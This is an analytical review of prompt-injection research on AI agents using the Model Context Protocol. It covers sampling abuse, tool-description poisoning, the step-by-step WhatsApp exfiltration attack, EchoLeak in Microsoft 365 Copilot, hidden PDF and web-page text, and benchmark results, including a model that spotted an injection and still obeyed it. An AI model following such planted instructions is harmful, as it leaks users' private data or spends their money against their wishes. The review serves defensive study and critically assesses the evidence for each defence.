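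Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in these findings. Unit 42's article advertises the company's products for protecting AI systems, and Palo Alto Networks' *A Simplified Guide to MCP Vulnerabilities* carries the branding of one of them, Prisma AIRS. Independent tests are therefore desirable to establish how widespread the weakness is and how well the recommended filters work. The demonstrations still shouldn't be dismissed, as Unit 42 documents them with screenshots and qualifies them with a warning about other hosts.

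## A study that measured injection through sampling

Unit 42 showed that a server can misuse sampling but gave no success rate. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured one in *Breaking the Protocol*, published in January. Injection through sampling succeeded in 67.2% of their tests, more than any other type of attack they tried. The rate ranged from 58.3% to 72.1% depending on the model.

### The experiment

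Maloyan and Namiot built a set of tests called MCPBench, drawing on earlier agent benchmarks such as AgentDojo. They ran its 847 attack scenarios with five MCP servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. To find out how much MCP itself contributed, they also attacked agents that had the same tools without MCP.

The study reported four types of attack. In indirect injection, a tool retrieves outside content that contains an instruction. In tool response manipulation, a server tampers with the result of its own tool. In cross-server propagation, text from one server steers the agent's use of another server's tools. In sampling-based injection, the server puts the instruction in a sampling request, as Unit 42's code summariser did.

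| Type of attack | Same tools without MCP | MCP | Difference in percentage points | MCP with the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 18.4% |
| Tool response manipulation | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 14.2% |
| Cross-server propagation | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 8.7% |
| Sampling-based injection | None | 67.2% | None | 11.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 12.4% |

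### How much of the risk comes from MCP

Overall, attacks succeeded twice as often with MCP as without it. But sampling has no baseline, because ordinary tools have no standard way to request a model run, so the 67.2% figure doesn't measure how much risk sampling adds.

A better test would put the same instruction in a sampling request and in an ordinary tool result, a comparison that Unit 42 did not make either. The study's closest figure is 52.1% for manipulated tool results, about 15 points lower. This fits the idea that models follow a sampling prompt more readily because they are supposed to carry it out. But the scenarios may also have asked the model to do different things, which could account for some or all of the gap.

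According to the abstract, MCP raises success rates by "23–41%". These figures are percentage points, and they omit indirect injection, where the difference was 16.6 points. As relative increases, the three differences are 53%, 83% and 211%. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reuses the experiment and gives the full range of 16.6 to 41.6 points.

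The thesis also drops sampling from the comparison. Its 53.7% for MCP is the plain average of the three types that have a baseline, and the 26.4% without MCP is an average of the same three. The finding that attacks worked better through MCP therefore does not depend on the sampling result.

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that the weaknesses are in MCP's architecture and not in particular programs, but this is less clear. The model receives only the text that the host assembles, so identical text should have the same effect whether or not some of it travelled through MCP. The extra successes must come from what the host put into the context or how it labelled that text, and MCP leaves many of those choices to the host's developers. In the thesis, Maloyan is more cautious and says the rates apply only to the agents, tools and configurations tested.

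### Three hosts that probably had no sampling

Maloyan and Namiot also looked at three real hosts: Claude Desktop and the coding tools Cursor and Continue. They reported that none had a visual indicator for sampling, so users could not tell a server's message from their own.

More likely, these hosts did not support sampling at all. An older, undated copy of Model Context Protocol's community-maintained list, *Example Clients*, marks sampling as unsupported for all three. The May 2026 copy does not list sampling for any of them either. The evidence is weakest for Continue, because the older copy also says it supports "all MCP features".

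Maloyan and Namiot give Cursor's version as 0.44, but Cursor's *0.45.x · Changelog* lists MCP support as an addition in the 0.45 updates. Either the version number is wrong or the editor they describe could not connect to MCP servers.

A host that refuses sampling requests needs no indicator for them, and the 67.2% does not apply to it. The finding would matter for hosts that support sampling, but the older list marks only seven of 74 applications as doing so. One of the seven is GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, so the number of people exposed could still be large.

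The paper also wrongly describes servers as declaring the sampling capability. In the Model Context Protocol, the client has declared it since the first revision, so a host's developer can keep sampling off without checking any server's credentials.

Maloyan and Namiot also mistakenly cite a "v1.0" of the specification from December 2024, which makes it harder to tell which rules their analysis covers. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning* identifies versions by date, and the current one at that time was 2024-11-05. The November 2025 revision, released before the paper appeared, let servers include tools in sampling requests.

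### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to MCP called AttestMCP. (The abstract calls it MCPSec, which in the thesis is the name of a larger package that contains AttestMCP.) It has four main parts:

- **Signed capabilities.** An authority that the client trusts signs a certificate stating what a server may do. The client can then reject a server that claims more.
- **Authenticated messages.** Each message carries a short code calculated from its contents and a secret key. Someone who alters the message without the key cannot produce the matching code. Timestamps and single-use numbers prevent an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again.
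- **Origin labels.** A label marks text that came from a server through sampling, to distinguish it from what the user typed.
- **Consent between servers.** The client blocks data from one server from reaching another unless the user allows it.

The checks added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the results of earlier checks. That is short compared with a typical model run, which Maloyan puts at 300 to 800 milliseconds.

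Unit 42's malicious summariser would pass all of these checks if it had a valid certificate allowing it to summarise code and request sampling. When it sends a prompt asking for a summary and an unrelated story, nobody has altered the message, the label correctly names the summariser, and no data moves between servers. The model therefore writes the story at the user's expense.

Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this gap. They list attacks that AttestMCP does not address, including malicious content from a server with valid credentials and a user's first contact with a malicious server that never claimed to support AttestMCP. The second case would cover many fake servers that people install by mistake.

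The same limit applies to the agent's own actions. Maloyan explains in the thesis that a signature confirms where a message came from but not the intent behind it. If an injected instruction leads the agent to call a tool, the call goes through the legitimate client and gets a valid signature, just like a call the user wanted.

The thesis therefore relies on a different safeguard, a table of permitted tools and inputs. The client fixes this table at the start of a session, before any untrusted text arrives, and the model cannot extend it. If the agent may read a project's files but not write any, an injected instruction to save a file will fail however persuasive it is. The same instruction can still succeed in a folder where the table allows writing. The protection depends on how narrowly someone can define the permissions in advance, which is easier for a fixed task than for a general assistant.

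### What an origin label can and cannot do

If a host displayed a server's sampling prompt like any other message in the user role, it would look as if the user had written it. An origin label such as "written by the flight server" would show the user where the prompt came from.

The host can provide that label without cryptography, because the client that received the request already identifies the server. That information is lost only if the host discards it before displaying the prompt or passing it to the model. Authenticated messages also protect against tampering in transit, but a developer could add a visible label without waiting for a new protocol.

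Ordinary software can also act on a label. For example, a host could deny prompts from servers access to private files or set a lower token limit for them. The software enforces these rules whether or not the model can interpret the label.

The label is only more text in the model's context, and it would probably share the weakness that Ye and colleagues found in role labels.

Even a model that interpreted the label perfectly would have trouble using it against a malicious sampling request, because the legitimate part of the summariser's prompt and the request for a story come from the same server and carry the same label. The model should follow the first and ignore the second, so it has to determine which instructions belong to the task.

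A label can also name the immediate sender but not the original author. If an airline hid an instruction in its flight data and a non-malicious flight server copied it into a sampling prompt, the label would still name the flight server.

### The reported fall to 12.4%

Maloyan and Namiot added AttestMCP to the client and ran their tests again. The overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for sampling attacks fell from 67.2% to 11.3%. They credit isolation between servers and origin labels for the large drops in the success of cross-server and sampling attacks.

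The results assume that users carefully review requests to share data between servers, and part of the measured protection depends on this assumption. Maloyan and Namiot warn that real users may click "Allow" out of habit, and recommend studying how often people read such requests. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), which tested seven MCP clients against poisoned tool descriptions, also identifies habitual approval as a problem, particularly when an agent calls tools often.

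The 8.7% figure for cross-server attacks may overstate the protection most users would get. Maloyan and Namiot report it as AttestMCP's result in both their text and their main table of defence results, but it matches the figure for strict isolation in their comparison of settings, and strict isolation is not the default.

The results are also surprisingly good, because all three attack types with a baseline succeeded less often with AttestMCP than without MCP. Removing weaknesses that MCP introduced should bring the rates back to about the baseline, so AttestMCP must also do something that would help agents without MCP. For example, the success rate of indirect injection fell to 18.4%, against a baseline of 31.2%, although Maloyan and Namiot say that no protocol can solve the problem of malicious instructions in legitimately retrieved content. Tests that added one part of AttestMCP at a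 time could show where the benefit came from.

The two overall rates do not fit the rows of the table either. Only cross-server and sampling attacks have rates below 12.4% with AttestMCP, so they must make up a large share of any mix that averages 12.4%. These attacks also had the highest rates without AttestMCP, so any such mix of the four types would average at least 55.1% without it, above the reported 52.8%. The totals may include attacks that the table does not list, or the two totals may use different mixes. The discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on a large fall, but the exact size of the fall is unreliable.

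A more serious limitation is that Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and adapted to it. They reran their existing scenarios, so the 11.3% for sampling applies only to attacks designed for an unprotected client.

Later work on similar defences suggests that the timing of the checks matters. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) compared several defences in a local simulation with six types of misuse. Checking a server only when it connected blocked none, while a system that checked the server's current state at each call blocked all six.

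AttestMCP would also need wide adoption. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes another extension, notes that public MCP servers publish no such credentials today because there is no common format that every host could check. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain unsigned, users will choose a permissive mode that accepts them, which would remove much of the benefit.

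### The lack of newer measurements

The three models in the study are now at least two generations behind current ones. Maloyan's thesis appeared in October 2026 but uses the same models and gives no success rate for sampling. A search of later research found no measurement of sampling attacks on 2026 models, though one may exist.

Other surveys of MCP attacks give sampling little attention. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, catalogued 31 types of attack, none of which uses sampling. They explain that attacks mostly target tools because every client supports tools, while support for other features varies. *MCP-DPT* includes sampling abuse but does not measure it.

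Newer models resist injection better elsewhere, but that is a poor guide to how they would handle sampling, where they are supposed to follow the server's prompt. They might still be better at spotting requests that do not belong in the task, and a new test would have to measure this.

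## Tool descriptions that carry instructions: the WhatsApp demonstration

A malicious server can steer an agent without using sampling by putting instructions into a tool description, which the host adds to the model's context when the server connects. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this form of indirect prompt injection "tool poisoning". Invariant Labs sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

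The company's first tests used the code editor Cursor. The description of a calculator tool led the agent to read private files and pass their contents to the tool. In a second test, the calculator's description referred to an email tool from a different, trusted server. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Six days later, the company again used one server to influence how an agent used another, this time to obtain private WhatsApp messages.

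### How the attack worked

In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user's agent connects to a trusted server that can list WhatsApp chats and send messages, and to the attacker's server, which offers a tool that returns a fact of the day. The two servers are not connected to each other.

1. The user approves the fact tool, which has a harmless description at this point.
2. The second time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a new description of the same tool. This one contains instructions about sending WhatsApp messages.
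3. The user asks about their chats, and the WhatsApp server returns recent messages, which enter the context.
4. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The agent substitutes the attacker's number and adds the messages it retrieved earlier.
5. The user approves the call, and the WhatsApp server sends the message.

WhatsApp's encryption did not help because the message went out from the user's own account. The fact tool never ran, and the attacker's server code did nothing harmful, so running the server in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do, would not have helped either.

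Invariant Labs says the attack can expose a user's entire chat history if that history is in the agent's context. The published instructions covered only a list of recent messages from an earlier lookup, so the size of the leak depends on what the agent has already retrieved. The company does not report which model it used or how many attempts it made, so the demonstration gives no success rate.

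### Influence before any tool call

Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" because the attacker's text reaches the model before the security checks begin. In its own test, a tool description changed the commands that agents ran through other tools. Claude Desktop was among the hosts affected.

The attack gets around two of the protocol's protections. Under the March 2025 specification, in a copy from Glama (2025), hosts were to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the attacker's tool never ran, so the consent rule never applied to it. Hosts were also to treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. This second rule is hard to apply because the model needs the descriptions to choose between tools.

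The other protection is that servers are separate and cannot exchange messages. But the host puts all their tool descriptions into one context, so the model can carry out one server's instructions with another server's tools.

In the WhatsApp case, the attacker's server influenced how the agent used the WhatsApp server but never received the private messages. The agent got them from the WhatsApp server and passed them back to the same server. A rule that requires consent before data moves between servers, as in AttestMCP, might therefore not have applied.

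### A description that changed after approval

Security researchers call a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it a "rug pull". It works because hosts typically tie approval to the tool's name or the current session, not to the exact text of its description. According to *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, clients usually do not recheck the full definition at each call. If the name and version stay the same, the user may not be asked to approve the tool again.

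Invariant Labs found that some hosts showed the description at installation, but none announced later changes. Even a user who read the description carefully would have approved the harmless version. Changing the description after approval also lets an attacker activate the instructions briefly or only for selected users, which makes the attack harder to trace.

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another. A server can still change its list over time, and a malicious server could ignore the rule.

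### What the user could see

| Point in the attack | What entered the agent's context | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A harmless description | The same description, if the host displayed it |
| Second start | A description with instructions about WhatsApp | No notice of the change |
| Looking up chats | Recent messages | A call to a trusted tool |
| Sending a message | The user's request | A prompt to approve the trusted sending tool, with a phone number and a short greeting |

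Cursor did ask the user for approval, although the NSA says the attack exposed messages "without user notice or approval". One clue in the approval prompt was the recipient's unfamiliar phone number, but many people would not recognise it as wrong because they rely on contact names. Another was the message field, which contained the stolen messages, but only the greeting was visible unless the user scrolled sideways.

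The confirmation prompt gave little warning because it matched the user's request. The user had asked the agent to send a message, and the prompt named the right tool from a trusted server. It did not show that a different server had influenced the inputs. An attentive user would have had a much better chance of noticing the attack if the prompt had shown the recipient's contact name and the full message, even without mentioning the attacker's server.

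### Two benchmarks from 2025

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured tool poisoning with 353 tools from 45 real servers. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to the model's system prompt beside a server's legitimate tools, then gave the model an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would do what the attacker wanted. The researchers report 1,348 test cases, although their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

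The tests covered 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 20 settings in all. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

Attacks that changed the inputs of a call the user wanted, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool had average success rates of 26.7% or 36.7%, depending on how they were triggered. Wang and colleagues suggest that changed inputs are harder for a model to detect because the call still fits the user's request.

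*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered more of the process. The researchers ran 2,000 attack instances of 12 types against ten models. The tools actually ran, and the researchers checked the result, for example whether a file had changed. The average success rate was 40.35%, but that average includes misleading tool names, false error messages and requests for unnecessary data, so it is not a rate for tool poisoning. Instructions in a tool description alone succeeded in 20.21% of tests. The rate was 0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66.89% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

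### Descriptions compared with tool results

Invariant Labs also attacked the WhatsApp agent without a malicious server. A stranger sent the user a message containing instructions. The agent read the message when it listed the chats, then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder than the first. The company suggested that models may give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions.

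In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, how often models followed instructions in tool descriptions varied greatly. GPT-5 followed them in 48.85% of tests, but followed a tool result that impersonated the user in only 0.33%. GPT-4o-mini followed instructions in descriptions in 2.62% of tests and the impersonating tool result in 91.80%. GPT-5 may have learned in training to rank tool results below other messages, which would not help with descriptions because the researchers put them in the system prompt. They did not test this explanation, and GPT-5 still followed instructions in retrieved documents in 30% of tests.

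The wording also has to suit the channel. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions written for tool results into tool descriptions, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8b fell to 0.1% with reasoning and 0% without. A low rate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, because the test may have used text unsuited to the channel.

### Were more capable models easier to steer?

Both benchmark papers conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because they are better at following instructions and using tools. The Qwen3 results from Wang and colleagues allow a fairly direct test of this, since the models belong to one family.

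| Model | Success rate with reasoning | Success rate without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-14b | 27.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235b | 50.6% | 17.2% |

Reasoning increased the success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. Size had no consistent effect, since the 14b model was the most resistant and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32b one. Wang and colleagues support their claim about size by comparing the 8b and 32b models, which leaves out the two results that do not fit.

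Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence for attacks in general. Across their ten models, the correlation between the share of user tasks completed and the overall attack success rate is about 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But for instructions in tool descriptions alone, it is only about 0.31, which is weak evidence with so few models. Part of the overall pattern may also arise because attacks that require several tool calls fail when a model is bad at calling tools, whether or not it recognises the attack.

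### Results from 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* contradicts a simple link between a model's capability and its vulnerability. The study tested 18 models in July 2026, using 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to the model. Of its 45 attack scenarios, 26 put the instructions in an ordinary tool description. Overall, the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time.

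Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, at 0.4%, and Amazon Nova Pro had the highest, at 49.7%. Anthropic's three newest models in the study were all below 2%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Among Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Safety training could explain these differences better than capability does, but the researchers could not observe that training directly.

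Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten tests, but in four of them it identified the prompt injection and still carried it out.

These figures need some caution because the scenarios came from published techniques, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers also confirmed that a planted secret reached their server in only 255 of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful. Many of the others called a dummy tool that could not send anything, so the number of leaks could have been higher with working tools.

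DeepSeek-R1 had a success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox but 3.6% in the 2026 study, so the newer models' low rates are best compared with those of other models in the same study.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found smaller improvements for WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The paper compared two older models with three newer ones on five attacks that relied on the wording of tool descriptions. The average success rate was 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models for three attacks and unchanged for the other two, one of which never worked on any model.

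### How much the host matters

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* argues that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. In November 2025, its researchers tried four poisoned tools on each of seven clients. Of the 28 attacks, five succeeded fully and seven partly. Four of the five full successes were on Cursor. However, Cursor used its default model selection, while most of the other clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison does not separate the client's effect from the model's. The researchers themselves attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusals.

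The 2026 framework study controlled for this by running the same models through every configuration. Nine of the twelve had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked descriptions for attacks. The framework still mattered for some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, whose rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. The study tested libraries rather than finished applications, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a well-designed approval prompt.

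### Pinned descriptions and notice of changes

Invariant Labs recommends pinning tools to the version the user approved. The client saves a hash (a short code that changes if the text changes) of the approved description. If a later description produces a different hash, the client can block the tool until the user reviews the new text. Trail of Bits recommends an alert whenever a server adds a tool or changes a description.

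A hash check on the tool description would have exposed the change in the WhatsApp attack if the client had kept the hash between sessions, since the description changed only when the server restarted. It would not protect someone who approved a malicious description at the start, and it would miss a change in the tool's code if the description stayed the same. *ETDI* gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later begins to upload financial documents.

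None of the frameworks in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* checks whether a tool's description has changed. When the researchers reported this problem, the maintainers of MCP's software development kit rejected the report, saying that the host's review of tool calls protects against such changes, not a notification that the attacker controls. But the attacker does not control a hash that the client calculates, and the WhatsApp demonstration shows how easily a user can approve a harmful call to a trusted tool.

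Evidence for pinning is limited. The closest is a simulation in *ACLE-MCP*, in which checking at each call worked far better than checking once at connection. The framework study tested a scanner that looks for suspicious text in descriptions, but did not test change detection. The scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained instructions for the model to use another tool from the same server.

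### Isolation between servers

To stop the WhatsApp attack, a host would have to keep the attacker's description out of any context in which the agent can send messages. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. A host could put the fact tool in a group for public information and run the WhatsApp tools in a separate conversation. This would be less convenient, since the agent could no longer look up a fact and send it to a friend in one task.

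The agency also recommends filtering outgoing connections, but a filter that allowed WhatsApp would probably have let the stolen messages through. Maloyan and Namiot's tests offer some support for isolation, since few cross-server attacks succeeded under their strictest setting. For users whose host has no such setting, Trail of Bits recommends disabling any server they are not using, which removes its descriptions from the context.

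## Hidden text in ordinary content: EchoLeak and two tests from 2026

Keeping servers apart does not help when malicious text arrives through a legitimate server. Invariant Labs' second WhatsApp attack needed only a message from a stranger. Emails, web pages and PDFs can also carry instructions, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install anything.

### How an email could make Copilot leak data

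EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could send an employee an email that caused Copilot to disclose private data, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Ravia worked at Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, which sells protection against such attacks.

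Only an organisation's staff can use its Copilot, but anyone can email them. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mail, files, internal sites and chats that the employee can access, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. This search could add the attacker's email to the context alongside internal documents. The model then followed the instructions in the email and copied sensitive material from the context into its answer. The answer was formatted so that displaying it made the employee's software send a request containing that material to the attacker's server.

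The "zero-click" attack depended on the employee using Copilot for normal work, but not on any mistake. In the reconstruction in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee first asks Copilot a question, and the search for an answer brings in the email. This fits Ravia's description of how Copilot retrieves material. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), which reports an interview with Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss, instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background.

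According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched. The context usually contains much less than the employee could open. He gives no success rate.

### What the employee could have noticed

Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, but the attack could keep the email out of those citations. Reddy and Gujral compare the visible result to a broken link or image. The data leaked as the answer appeared on screen, so an employee who became suspicious then would have been too late to stop it.

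The user in the WhatsApp demonstration at least had to approve the outgoing message. In EchoLeak, Copilot only answered a question, and the software that displayed the answer sent the data.

Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. This could mean that another configuration was safer, but neither man identifies one.

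### Microsoft's response

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman's interview with Gruss. It completed the fix on its own servers that month, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a fix. He said it took that long partly because the problem was new, so Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain it to them.

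GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the official record, CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", and recorded that an attack needed no special access and no user interaction. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or "high". Both gave the same scores for how easy the attack was and how much confidential data it exposed. Microsoft's overall rating is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk of altered data.

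Customers did not have to install anything. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published its advisory only for transparency. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes to the product. Copilot now removes some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, and organisations can now reportedly stop Copilot from using external communications in certain situations. The second change is more thorough, but it also stops Copilot from answering questions about a customer's email.

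Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak. Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true in the sense that researchers made it work on a commercial product with real defences.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), released on 4 June 2026, describes a later Copilot flaw that, like EchoLeak, let an outsider obtain information. It has the same title as the EchoLeak record, but the two flaws are separate. *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) reports that the security company Varonis found the later flaw and named it SearchLeak.

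### Three conditions for a leak

Aim Labs classed EchoLeak as an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives more practical criteria for recognising the danger. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. His other example is GitHub's official MCP server, which by itself gave an agent all three.

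| Condition | EchoLeak | GitHub's MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Copilot could read the employee's mail, files and chats | The agent could read private code repositories |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Anyone could email the employee | Anyone could post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project |
| A way to send data out | Displaying an answer could contact an outside server | The agent could submit a proposed code change containing private data |

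Each of these is useful, and many people want an agent because it can read their mail and act on it. But if any one of them is missing, this kind of theft fails, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack and follows the attacker's instruction completely. Researchers have designed agents so that one of the three is always missing.

Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, and he says vendors fixed almost all such flaws by blocking the route the data took out. Blocking every route is hard, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link can carry data to an attacker. It is harder still for people who connect tools from several MCP servers. One server may supply the private data, another the untrusted text and a third a way to send the data out, so no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

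The three conditions describe data theft, but an agent can cause other kinds of harm without meeting all of them. It can hide an urgent email from its user, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, without any way to send anything out, and it can pay a fraudulent bill without access to private documents.

### Why extracted text differs from the page

A web page's file contains words and rules for how a browser should display them. A text extractor usually keeps the words and discards the rules, because the model needs the words and the rules would take up space in its context. If the rules made a sentence invisible, the extractor still passes it on as ordinary text. The extractor is working as designed, because it is designed to collect text without checking whether a person could see it.

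PDFs have a similar gap. A PDF can contain both instructions for drawing a page and machine-readable text for searching, copying and screen readers, and the two don't have to match.

The form in which a model receives a page also affects how it responds to planted text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 different injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four forms. The last column below is calculated from the other two and excludes failed runs, which mostly occurred because the page was too long for the model.

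| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer | Followed it, as a share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain extracted text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page as drawn | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Full source code of the page | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Failed runs explain little of the difference. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the source code contains clues that a sentence is hidden, and that extraction removes the clues but keeps the sentence. This is plausible, but a snapshot may also omit some hidden text, which would lower the rate for a different reason. The experiment tested only summaries, so it does not show how often a complete agent would take a harmful action.

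A host could compare the extracted text with the page as displayed and warn the user about differences. This would raise some false alarms, because pages and documents also contain invisible text for good reasons, such as accessibility. It would also miss visible instructions, and an attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in an email that nobody opens.

### The quiz with a sixth problem

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026), the planted text looked like part of the user's own task. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version's machine-readable text also had a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. He gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

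With the normal quiz, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered one, both also solved the sixth problem, correctly.

Both Claude and Codex told the user about the hidden problem. Claude explained in its answer sheet that the problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex also said the problem was not part of the visible quiz. It added that it treated notes aimed at AI systems as "document content, not instructions", then gave the solution.

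The altered PDF contained other planted requests, including one for the assistant's provider and version and one for a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with these. Both also answered the questions in their printed order, although Howard had swapped two of them in the underlying text.

Howard is concerned that a stranger's text expanded the task. The user had asked for answers to a quiz that, as far as they could see, had five problems. One could defend the assistants because the request was for a complete answer sheet, and a careful human helper who found an extra problem might also solve it and mention where it came from. Because both assistants disclosed the extra problem, the user could delete the answer, and the attack would have counted as a failure in most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition.

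Defences that look for suspicious instructions could still miss this kind of text. Unit 42's story was unrelated to the code summary, but an algebra problem belongs in an algebra quiz, and the only sign of trouble was that it didn't appear on the printed page. If an agent orders supplies from a list, a similar extra line could cost the user money before they read the explanation.

The test produced four answer sheets, one from each assistant for each version. Howard could not control how either assistant processed the PDF, so the sheets show that this can happen but not how often.

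### The council page with six instructions

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tried more obviously hostile text and got a better result. In September 2026, he published a fake council page about bin collections that listed the subscription price as £52. He planted six instructions in it for any AI system that read the page: to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him the subscription was free.

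His text extractor removed two of the six because they were in parts of the page it does not treat as text. The other four reached the model in the same form as the collection days. A person viewing the page would have seen only one of those four.

Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the AI gave the correct price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and did not act on them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, sent emails or extra agents.

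On paper, the research agent met all of Willison's conditions, since it read a stranger's page, could send email and ran on a system with private configuration files. The model's refusal was enough this time, but Saxton does not rely on it, because the next page will use different wording. His system runs a separate program before each tool call. Once an agent has read a web page, the program blocks every later call in that run that would write, send or execute something. The program never had to act in this trial, so the trial did not measure how well it works. Saxton tests it separately by replaying tool calls.

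Three clean runs are also weak evidence about the models. A system that obeyed planted instructions half the time would still produce three clean runs about one time in eight.

The two tests used different systems, so they do not show which assistant is safer. The results may differ partly because emailing configuration files has nothing to do with bins, whereas solving an equation fits a quiz. But the false claim about the subscription did fit the question, and the assistants still rejected it, perhaps because the page also gave the real price.

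### Attempts and harm in the wild

Criminals were trying this on public websites by the middle of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page for programmers contained instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. In the other, a site impersonating the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained instructions for agents to treat it as genuine.

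Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of the models made the payment. Two models wrongly judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. These results show that the attacks could work on some agents, but not that anyone lost money through one, because the payments took place in Zscaler's test environment and the report identifies no victims.

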